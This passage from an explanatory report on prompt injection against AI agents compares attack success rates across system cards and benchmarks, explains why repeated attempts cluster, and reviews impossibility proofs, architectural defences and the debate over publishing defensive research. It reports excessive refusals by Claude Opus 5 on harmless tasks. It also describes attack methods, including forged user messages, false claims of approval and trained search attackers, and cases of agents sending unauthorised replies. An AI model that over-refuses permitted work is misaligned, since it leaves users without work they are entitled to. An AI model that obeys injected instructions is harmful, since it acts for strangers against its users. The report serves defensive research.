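| Coding, original Shade | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.3% / 0.09% | 9.70% / 2.42% | 9.26% / 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% / 18.21% | 19.47% / 15.76% | 86.87% / 34.09% | 56.87% / 12.80% |
| Computer use | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 2.50% / 1.93% | 0.07% / 0.07% |
| Browser | 2.09% / 0% | 0.28% / 0% | 6.04% / 0.09% | 2.64% / 0% |

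On the original coding test, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, although the attacker and the scenarios were the same. The likely reason is that the September tests included a fallback to older models for the first time, to match what users get. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a dangerous request about cybersecurity or biology, the product may pass it to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1.

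A safeguard against misuse therefore made the product easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, but none of 369 succeeded when Fable 5.1 answered by itself. The comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

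The fallback mattered less in the browser test. It accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, but auto mode stopped all 29. The only browser attack that got past auto mode was against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

The September card also corrects an error found by Gray Swan. Runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest models had in fact used thinking. For Opus 5 in computer use, the July rate under that label was 0.39%, with one of 14 scenarios vulnerable. The September rate is 3.57%, with four scenarios vulnerable. Some of the increase may come from the fallback, but anyone who had turned thinking off because of the July figures would have underestimated the risk.

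### A stronger attacker for coding agents

The second row of the table shows that the success rate depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Without probes, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the original version on the same 40 scenarios. With probes, it still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, and at least once in 200 tries on every scenario.

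Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" because Gray Swan trains the attacker on the scenarios it will face in the test. An attacker targeting a popular open-source project could get nearly the same practice on a copy of the project. Anthropic considers the evaluation a useful stress test and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

The probes stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but less than a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. A company therefore can't assume that a probe will help one model as much as it helped another. The attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may look less like instructions, which would give a probe less to recognise.

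Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate with probes on, at 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. All the successful attacks came when Opus 4.8 was answering. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without being hijacked. This is better evidence than the 369 requests in the older test, but the classifier had again chosen which requests reached it.

In August 2026, a researcher reportedly compromised Claude Code running Opus 5 in 60% to 80% of trials. Anthropic had published a far lower rate, 0.18%, for coding with probes in July, but both figures can be right because they measure different things. A researcher who demonstrates an attack normally reports how reliably the finished version works on a chosen task. Anthropic's figure is an average over 8,000 attempts in 40 scenarios by an attacker trained on older models. Given the results of the September stress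 test, a high success rate for a well-prepared attack on Opus 5 is unsurprising.

### One attempt and fifteen attempts

Gray Swan, working with government institutes and AI developers, also built a benchmark that tests models from several companies. Its scenarios involve coding, general tool use and computer use, and the attacker's goals are serious, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. For the version in the July card, Gray Swan used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that contestants had written against various models. It chose attacks that worked on more than one model.

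After one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. After fifteen attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. A single attempt on Sol was more likely to work than fifteen on Opus 5. Attackers succeeded more often against the smaller versions of GPT-5.6 than against Sol, with rates of 30.4% and 43.9% after fifteen attempts.

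If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate for one attempt. For Sol, *p* is 0.031, so the predicted rate after fifteen attempts is 1 − 0.969^15, or about 37.6%. The table compares this prediction with Gray Swan's results.

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, formula | Fifteen attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
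| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

All the measured rates are lower than predicted. Rounding explains part of the difference for Opus 5, since a rate published as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which gives a prediction of 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the difference for Sol, where the prediction is almost twice the measured rate.

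The gap grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

The formula's estimate is too high because attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in them. Suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.22 × 14%, or 3.1%. After fifteen attempts, about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios have been successfully attacked, so the overall rate is 0.22 × 90%, or just under 20%. These invented numbers produce rates very close to both of Sol's results, though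 the real differences between scenarios are no doubt less extreme.

The same holds for any mix of easy and hard scenarios. If scenario *s* has its own success rate *p*_s, the chance of at least one success in a scenario chosen at random is

the average over *s* of [ 1 − (1 − *p*_s)^*k* ].

For *k* greater than one, the expression in brackets rises more and more slowly as *p*_s grows. If an attack on a scenario is certain to succeed within five attempts, the other ten cannot raise that scenario's success rate. The average over scenarios with different success rates is therefore always lower than the value the formula gives for their average rate.

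Successful attacks were extremely clustered in Anthropic's computer-use test. In the July run, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and all 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded in 7.5% of 200 attempts. If every scenario had the same 0.54% success rate, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. The average therefore greatly understates the risk for a user whose work resembles the one scenario where attacks succeeded.

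Clustering also matters when an attacker sends the same injection to many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 0.2%, one might expect two victims, but the email may well fail in all of them or work in a large share. An attacker who can test emails beforehand will send one that works in many inboxes.

The formula can underestimate the success rate when the attacker learns from earlier tries. Gray Swan's contestants wrote their attacks in advance, so the results of the first 14 tries could not improve the fifteenth. Kurakin and colleagues' agents improved their injections over successive tries, and their success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% after 150 tries to 34% after 320. If the chance of success per try had stayed constant, the rate would have reached only about 26% after 320. The test used 100 scenarios, so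 some of the gap between 26% and 34% could be luck.

### What each company publishes

Anthropic's system cards are the most detailed of these sources on prompt injection. They report results for each surface separately, with and without safeguards, and give both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. The most recent card with a section on the subject is the November 2026 card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The prompt injection tables for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 show how much the safeguards reduce successful attacks, but not how often they raise false alarms or how many legitimate tasks they interrupt.

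| Company | What the rates describe | Who or what attacked | How the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude in coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards | Gray Swan's Shade, and professional red teamers | Share of attempts, and share of scenarios broken in 10 or 200 attempts |
| OpenAI | GPT models in simulated tasks and in-house tests | GPT-Red | Mostly the average over all attempts |
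| Google | Gemini models calling tools, mostly without outer protections | Teams of Gemini agents | Share of scenarios broken in up to 320 tries |

Companies count successful attacks differently enough to reverse a ranking. Wallace and colleagues report that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is an average per attempt, and OpenAI had used GPT-Red's output to train Sol. Kurakin and colleagues report 34% for Gemini 4 Argon, which is the share of scenarios in which indirect injection succeeded within 320 tries. These figures therefore don't show that Sol is more resistant than Argon.

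Companies also define a successful attack differently. In its main experiment, Google counted harmless tool calls that the user had not asked for, while Gray Swan's benchmark counts only harmful actions that can't be undone. A model that follows harmless injected instructions but refuses dangerous ones would do badly on the first test and well on the second.

An outside test gives a fairer comparison because all the models face the same attacks. But Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's lead. It could also overstate that lead, because models that took part in the contests tend to do worse, since contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic noted in July that this made the result for Gemini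 3.1 Pro hard to compare, and in September it stopped reporting results for models that contestants had recently targeted.

Scores also change when the benchmark does. By September, Gray Swan's set had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. The new result includes the fallback to Opus 4.8 as well as the new attacks. Fable 5.1 had the best result of any model tested, with rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after fifteen. But only five attacks on it succeeded in about 7,100 runs, so a few more would have changed its score noticeably.

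The best model from another company in that test was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts. Against the same model, Google's teams of agents succeeded in 69% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 94% after 320. The two tests differed in the attackers' goals, the number of tries and possibly the protections, and a customer's idea of the risk would depend heavily on which result they saw.

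Some published results don't show how often attacks succeed when the attacker persists. VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo raised its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by continuing over several turns, and that OpenAI's system card had no comparable measurement. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, but the omission matters just as much for injection. OpenAI's defence score of more than 97% on its own indirect injection tests and Gray Swan's 3.1% attack success rate for a single attempt on Sol look similar, but only Gray Swan's result includes a rate for fifteen attempts, which is 20%.

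## Whether prompt injection can be fully prevented

Attack success rates fell substantially in 2026, but few people who work on prompt injection expect them to reach zero and stay there. In December 2025 OpenAI called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that it "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a July 2026 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls prevention "impossible in the general case" but adds that people are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases.

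The most optimistic view rests on the 2026 scores. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 was nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, where no attack had succeeded in the browser test. That doesn't contradict Schneier, because a test only covers specific cases. But a reader of Schneier's post objected that the paper it links to as proof is about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might not have the weakness. People who call prevention impossible can in fact mean quite different things:

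- current models can't reliably treat a piece of text as mere data;
- no model built on the present architecture could;
- no system of any design could, if it has to act usefully on untrusted text.

### How current models decide who is speaking

There is good evidence that current models are unreliable in this way. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how a model internally identifies who wrote a text. In training data, role labels and writing style always go together, so text labelled as the user's also looks like a user's question. To separate the two, the researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text inside five different role labels and looked at how the model represented them.

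When a text's role label conflicts with its style, the style has more influence on the model. An injection that imitates a trusted role can therefore gain that role's authority inside the model, even though it is correctly labelled. A plain statement that the next lines come from the user has a similar effect. This helps explain why adaptive attackers keep succeeding, though models trained differently from today's might not behave this way.

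### What the impossibility proofs show about models

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that better training can't solve the problem. They consider models that process instructions and data through the same internal representations, and ask for a property called semantic-faithful control. If two untrusted texts *u* and *u*′ have the same meaning, the model should make the same decisions after reading either one:

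*u* ≡ *u*′ ⇒ *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′),

where *s* is the trusted instruction and *C* stands for decisions such as whether to call a tool or refuse a request. For example, encoding a request in base64 should not change whether the model refuses it. The proof has three steps:

1. Untrusted text influences the model's decisions, because a model that ignored it would be useless.
2. The model can't always tell where text came from. Let *D* measure how far apart its representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With equal amounts of both, even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability ½(1 − *D*). If *D* is 0.9, that is 5%.
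3. Anyone can encode the same message in endless ways, and training covers only some of them. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Finite training therefore can't guarantee that the property holds for every encoding. Pant and colleagues go further and conclude that the property must fail for some encoding, but the proof doesn't establish this. A calculator that has passed a thousand tests isn't guaranteed to be right on every sum, but it could be.

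The second step also assumes that the representations overlap in the parts of the network that matter. The supporting measurements on Llama 3.1 8B compare system prompts with chat messages, so they mix differences in role with differences in content and don't prove any overlap. A bigger problem is that a model could fully satisfy semantic-faithful control without resisting injection, for example by obeying the stranger's email in every possible encoding.

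*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that a wrapper can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose the safe prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … come ever closer to a prompt *x*\* that lies exactly on the boundary of what counts as safe. The wrapper *W* changes none of them, so by continuity

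*W*(*x*\*) = lim *W*(*x*ₙ) = lim *x*ₙ = *x*\*.

The borderline prompt also gets through unchanged. If the danger rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, the wrapper can't change some nearby prompts enough to make them safe. But continuity is a strong assumption, because real text consists of separate tokens and a single added word can reverse its meaning. The result also doesn't cover most detectors, because they reject suspicious text instead of rewriting it.

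### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Pant and colleagues exclude architectures that enforce a separation between trusted and untrusted text, and cite ASIDE as an early example. A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "send" has the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the embeddings of data tokens. Software that knows the source of each token groups the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

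(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*).

A pair of numbers (3, 1) in an instruction becomes (−1, 3) in data. An attacker can't write anything that turns off this rotation, because the software applies it according to where the text came from.

Zverev and colleagues then gave six models ordinary instruction training without any examples of attacks. On average, ASIDE reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a set based on StruQ's attacks. When they gave the injected tokens the embeddings of instructions instead, the model followed the injections almost twice as often, so the rotation does affect whether the model follows them. But the rotation only marks where text came from, and the model still has to learn how to use that information, so an architecture can fall outside Pant and colleagues' theorem and still be vulnerable.

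Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, intervene in the attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. If a head gives token *j* a weight of *w*_j, and *g*_j is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's source, the token's new share of the head's attention is

*g*_j *w*_j / Σ_i *g*_i *w*_i.

If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injection, setting *g* to 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text raises the request's share from 50% to about 91%. Each head learns its own values of *g*, so some can still attend fully to untrusted text, which the model needs to do to summarise it.

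Shilov and colleagues trained attacking models by reinforcement learning and tested them on InjecAgent. The table gives the success rate of the best attacker against each version of two open-weight models.

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign training | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Heads of Security also did less damage to ordinary abilities. On a general knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 56% undefended, 55% with Heads of Security and only 16% with SecAlign. Agents using ASIDE completed just 10% of AgentDojo's tasks.

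The low attack success rates may partly reflect weak attackers. The attacker trained against the defended GPT-OSS-20B succeeded so rarely during training that it had little to learn from, and an attacker trained on the SecAlign version did better. Attackers with access to the model's weights could still reach a 50% success rate, though they needed about three times as much computation. So changes to the architecture can make a model much harder to hijack, but they don't guarantee that it won't be hijacked. Shilov and colleagues also limit their method to cases where outside text is meant only as data.

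### When the user wants the agent to follow instructions in data

A user may tell an agent to "follow the setup steps on this page". The agent has to follow some of the page's instructions to do the task, but if it follows all of them, anyone who can edit the page can control it. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help, because the user has asked the agent to treat some of the data as instructions.

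In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. They reviewed 41 papers on defences published up to October 2025 and judged that 34 of the defences can't support these tasks, because they treat the user's request as the only source of authority.

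They also built a benchmark, AgentPI, with 200 cases in banking, travel, office and chat settings. It has five types of attack, each aimed at a different way an agent relies on outside text. They tested eight defences, including Progent and MELON, using GPT-4o mini.

| What the agent is doing | What the attacker does | Attack success with Progent or MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool the user named | Gets the agent to use a different tool | Near zero |
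| Taking a value from a record, such as a bill to split | Adds a false correction to the total | Little better than no defence |
| Checking a condition, such as whether a balance exceeds $5,000 | Plants a false balance | Little better than no defence |
| Working something out, such as who paid the most | Asserts a false answer | Little better than no defence |
| Following instructions the user told it to follow | Adds harmful instructions | Near zero |

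The defences could stop a clearly prohibited action, but not a permitted action based on false information. Progent kept attack success rates near zero, but utility without an attack fell below 30%. It ran about a fifth faster than the undefended agent because it refused so many tasks early. Prompt-based defences such as sandwiching preserved utility but did little to stop attacks.

AgentPI has only 40 cases per attack type, and Wang and colleagues ran it on one small model from 2024. Their results also don't cover defences built later. ROPE, published later in 2026, handled such tasks far better than Progent on AgentDyn, but still lost some utility.

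Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, offer a formal argument that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The statement may be true, or an attacker may have made it up. If the agent has no way to check, it has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability *p*. Then

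probability of paying the attacker + probability of refusing the genuine request = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

No policy can make both errors unlikely if the agent can't tell the two cases apart. This applies to a human clerk as much as to an AI agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they don't prove such cases exist in every deployment, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, the theorem no longer applies if the agent can look up the approval in the company's records. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible but not something they prove.

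Their experiments show that current agents are far from handling such claims well. In one, a model wrote emails intended to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by including a forged earlier message from the user. However, the agent could not make the most obvious checks, because its instructions told it to send emails without asking the user and it had no tool for looking up what the user had really written.

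Training a model to ignore injections didn't help against false claims of permission either. When the user had asked only for a summary but an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, the undefended Llama 3.3 70B replied 54.0% of the time, and Meta SecAlign, which has this training, replied 88.2% of the time. Clearer instructions from the user worked better. In another test, an email thread combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of scenarios, but never when the user had said that outside communication needed approval. Some of these failures therefore come from vague instructions, which users and developers can make clearer.

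### Guarantees against particular harms

Software can guarantee that certain harms won't happen even if the model is easy to fool. CaMeL does this for tool calls that untrusted text might try to add. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs for a simpler control called a fence. Once the agent reads untrusted text, the fence silently blocks every tool call that an injection could make, so injections are harmless whatever the agent's plan.

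In the inbox example, the assistant could still summarise the twelve emails, but after reading them it could no longer open the contracts folder or send anything. The basic proof covers injections that trigger a single tool call. Defending against an injection that can start a whole program also requires a sandbox. An assistant that handles one request after another must get its tools back between requests, and the proof then also requires the assumption that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

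These proofs refute the broadest version of the impossibility claim, since a system can summarise untrusted email usefully without any risk of an injection sending out the contracts. They don't help when the task needs the blocked tools, such as when the user wants the assistant to reply. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds that systems which track the source of information still need a classifier in some cases, such as when the attacker is an insider or a source is mislabelled.

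### The comparison with fraud

OpenAI likens prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which people keep under control but don't eliminate. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company's aim to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" by finding attacks earlier and closing gaps faster. The comparison works well for the forged approval, since a human assistant might believe the same email. In both cases, a company can reduce the damage with spending limits and a second approval for large payments.

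Prompt injection is less like deceiving a person when a model mistakes a stranger's sentence for its user's command, an error that a human assistant would rarely make. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so an injection that works on one may work on many others, whereas people differ in what they fall for. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who doubts that AI browsers are worth the risk for everyday users until there are clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

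Older software flaws give some reason for hope. Buffer overflows let attackers put data into a computer's memory and have it run as code. Pant and colleagues estimate that it took about three decades to bring them under control, through hardware that blocks data from running as code, safer programming languages and other measures. SQL injection peaked around 2010, according to David C, and is now rare on websites, but only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches. Both older problems became manageable largely because engineers could separate code from data. Even with a perfect separation, an agent would still have to judge which setup steps on a web page are safe to follow.

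## Arguments for and against publishing defensive research

If no single fix will end prompt injection, defences will need repair for years, so it matters who can work on them. Companies have the models, and they know which attacks got through their products and which training reduced those attacks. They publish some of this knowledge but keep much of it private.

### What outsiders can't do with a closed defence

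When Chen and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley released Meta SecAlign in July 2025, the strongest model-level defences belonged to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which had not published the code and data needed to reproduce them. The researchers argue that withholding this material holds back research, because attackers and defenders have traditionally advanced computer security by studying each other's work.

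One problem with closed defences is that outsiders cannot properly compare the training methods behind them. To find out whether one method beats another, a researcher applies both to the same starting model and runs the same tests, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-5. Static injections in the SEP documents succeeded 57.6% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 7% of the time against Meta SecAlign 70B, but on AgentDojo GPT-5 did better, with an attack success rate of 0.2% compared with 1.9%. Outsiders cannot tell whether these differences come from the defensive training, the rest of GPT-5's training or how each system labels untrusted text. Companies also update their hosted models, so the version a researcher tested may be gone before anybody can repeat the experiment.

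Another problem is that gradient attacks need the model's weights. When Chen and colleagues ran one against Meta SecAlign 70B, it succeeded on 47.3% of the AlpacaFarm documents, compared with 0.5% for handwritten attacks. Outsiders testing a closed model can't run this attack, so they might conclude that the model is safer than it is.

### A false sense of security

Nasr and colleagues admit that somebody could misuse their attack methods, but they think withholding them is more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear robust. Their results support this, since a developer who had only AgentDojo's standard attack would have thought GPT-5 Mini was safe.

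Outside testing can also reveal problems that a company's own figures leave out, such as an overcautious model failing to do legitimate tasks. For *SecPO*, a paper on a successor to Meta SecAlign, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on the 60 harmless tasks in AgentDyn. It completed 70.0% of them, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for an undefended Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters. They read the records and found that excessive refusals explained much of Claude's low score.

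Kerckhoffs's principle, which Nasr and colleagues use to justify testing against an attacker who knows the defence, gives only limited support to publication. Under the principle, designers should not depend on secrecy, but they don't have to publish a design whose secrecy is still slowing attackers down. The designer of a cipher can publish the whole design because its security rests on a short key that users can change, but a trained model has no such key. If a defence fails once attackers understand it, hiding its design may protect users for a while. The principle does imply that a company should test its product as though the design had already leaked, and should not count on secrecy for lasting protection.

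### Developers who can't pay for their own research

A company with a few employees can't repeat what OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and may not be able to afford even much smaller projects. Chen, Peng and colleagues tried 240 injections for each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million attempts in total. Each attempt needed a reply from the model in training and a score from a judging model. The run took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, although the model had only 8 billion parameters.

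They then released the best injection found for each example. Other developers can train on these without generating their own attacks, a step that took seven hours on eight processors for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Developers who lack the resources to train can download the finished model, and a compressed version runs on one high-end consumer graphics card.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, a statement launching a group of more than a hundred companies and foundations, extends the argument to security work in general. Its main example is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Closed AI tools could not tell the investigators from attackers and blocked their analysis, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The example is a good argument for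 having capable open models ready for emergencies, but it has little bearing on whether to publish defences against prompt injection. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in open models, because it sells the chips used to run them.

### What there is to publish

Companies can publish some kinds of material and withhold others, though people often argue as if they had to publish everything or nothing. The table gives a rough assessment of six kinds.

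| Material | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack examples | High, for training and testing | High while a product is still vulnerable, otherwise low |
| Evaluation code | High, for finding out whether a defence survives adaptive attacks | Considerable, because the testing program is also an attack program |
| Training recipes | High for anyone who trains models | Low, unless the defence relies on a hidden step |
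| Model weights | High, for research and direct use | Considerable and permanent |
| System designs | High | Low for the general design, higher for one company's settings |
| Incident data | High, because so little exists | Low for totals, higher for details of what worked |

The risk from an attack example depends on what it works against. A working injection for a live email assistant is dangerous until the vendor fixes the flaw. The injections that Chen, Peng and colleagues released were optimised against a small public model, and most contain harmless instructions, such as to give an anagram of a word. They would probably not work well against a commercial agent, since injections optimised on one small model rarely worked on commercial models in Hofer and colleagues' tests.

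A company can also publish tests with the attacks left out. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set that OpenAI released in March 2026. Each task has a privileged instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, an empty slot for the attack, and a short Python program that checks whether the model's reply obeyed the instruction. In its own training, OpenAI used a model without safety guardrails to write a new attack for the slot each time. The training raised the share of human attacks that GPT-5 Mini resisted from 63.8% to 88.2%, while its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Anyone else who uses the tasks has to supply their own attacker. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe OpenAI's release as incomplete and say that training recipes on the scale companies use remain proprietary.

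Whether to publish evaluation code is harder to judge. Nasr and colleagues described their search attack in detail but did not release the code, although they had written that publishing their methods was necessary. Chen, Peng and colleagues rebuilt it with cheaper models and published their version, which can make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200 in total. Attackers can run it for the same price, but withholding the original code probably hindered academics more than criminals. Attackers could already have built the program from the published description, and ordinary coding assistants have written attacks of this kind after reading a defence's code.

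Publishing a training recipe helps attackers little, because a search attack needs only the model's replies. Publication helps them more when a defence relies on something hidden. For example, the search attack did better against MELON once the attacker knew how its second run worked.

Published weights let attackers practise in private, where they have no account to lose and no company is watching for failed attempts. The weights also let researchers compare a model before and after defensive training to see what changed inside it, and Chen, Peng and colleagues released pairs of models for this purpose. Meta tries to limit the risk by asking people who download the smaller model for their full legal name, date of birth and organisation (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, *Meta-SecAlign-8B*). Meta then knows who took a copy but can't stop that person from passing it on.

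A company can publish a system's design and keep its own settings private. Progent remained effective in a small test in which the attacker knew how it worked. A company's list of permitted sites is more sensitive. Salesforce's list, for example, contained a domain that anybody could register. But researchers found that flaw before any known attacker did, and they might have missed it if the list had been harder to discover.

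Publishing incident data may offer the best balance of benefit and risk. The right threshold for a detector depends on how rare attacks are, but nobody has published a count for private email, and Google gave only a growth rate for the web. A monthly total from one large email provider would help every developer setting a threshold, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it. The obstacles are customers' privacy and the company's reputation. Delaying and aggregating the figures would at least protect privacy.

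### The case for keeping defences private

The MELON result is direct evidence that knowing a defence makes it easier to beat. A company might reply to Nasr and colleagues that even temporary secrecy is useful. If attackers need an extra three months to work out how a check operates, the company may have replaced it by then. In the meantime, attackers have to experiment on the real product, where the company can notice their failed attempts.

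Chen, Peng and colleagues, who publish their own work, make a related argument about the tools for producing attacks. Current adaptive attacks rely on language models to write and improve the injections. If the best models refuse, attackers must use weaker ones, while defenders with authorised access can use the strongest to generate training data. Google's experiment with teams of agents suggests this could make a large difference, since Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack until the attacker was equally strong.

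Chen, Peng and colleagues offer the benefit as a hypothesis, and the restriction is only partial so far. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help them construct attacks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash helped. Refusals also affect researchers. The low-cost attack program that Chen, Peng and colleagues released runs on models from MiniMax and DeepSeek, and an academic without a company's authorisation would face the same refusals as a criminal. The proposal therefore depends on companies giving outside researchers access to models that help them construct attacks but refuse everyone else.

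Once developers release a model's weights, they can't fix or restrict the copies people have already downloaded. People have downloaded Meta SecAlign about 16,000 times, and if somebody finds a flaw in it, its developers can only release a better version and hope that users switch. A company that hosts its own model can deploy a fix to all its users. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers without customers having to install anything, and OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained agent. Publishing the details of a flaw before such a fix would put users at risk, and even afterwards the details could help somebody attack a competitor's product with the same weakness.

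Cost is another argument against publishing. A company pays for the processors, staff and red teamers, but a rival can quickly train on the published results. Developers now advertise how well their models resist injection, so a better defence can also attract customers. If every company expects to copy the others, each has less reason to invest.

This is a serious objection to releasing full recipes and weights, though OpenAI evidently thought IH-Challenge was worth giving away. It applies less to publishing test results or incident totals, which rivals can't turn into a product. Methods are also hard to keep secret because researchers change jobs. Chuan Guo, for example, co-led Meta SecAlign at Meta and was later a lead author on IH-Challenge at OpenAI.

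### Disclosure in ordinary software

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The waiting period protects users if the vendor fixes the flaw promptly, and the finder's right to publish puts pressure on vendors that are slow to act.

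The disclosure of EchoLeak went as intended, with no known attack on a customer. The flaw in Cline's bug-sorting agent supports both sides of the argument. Cline acted on Adnan Khan's private report only after he went public, and an intruder then used a credential that the company had missed. The private report alone had not got the flaw fixed, which favours publication, but publication may also have helped the intruder find it.

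Attackers can discover a flaw even if researchers don't publish it. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite an Amazon report that attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell, a flaw in the web programming language PHP, before its public disclosure in October 2026.

Coordinated disclosure fits some prompt injection flaws better than others. A web request that leaks data or an over-privileged credential is an ordinary software flaw, which a vendor can fix on a specific date. When the weakness is in the model itself, retraining may only lower an attack's success rate, for example from 40% to 2%, and nobody has agreed on what rate counts as fixed. The same technique may also work on models from several companies, so the finder would have to warn all of them and wait for the slowest. In these cases it makes more sense to publish the general technique early, so that all developers can test for it, and to hold back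 working injections for particular products.

### Meta SecAlign as a test case

Meta SecAlign has been public long enough to check some of these predictions. Its developers released the weights, code and training recipe in July 2025, when static attacks had low success rates against it. In October, Nasr and colleagues broke it with their search attack. The same month, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against SecAlign-style training and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Several of these researchers worked at Meta and had helped to develop SecAlign or Meta SecAlign, so they were publishing attacks on their own approach. *Learning to Inject* (2026) later reported the same pattern with another trained attacker. Its learned attacks worked on the 70B model, although attacks built from fixed templates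 almost never did, and the agent often still completed the user's task.

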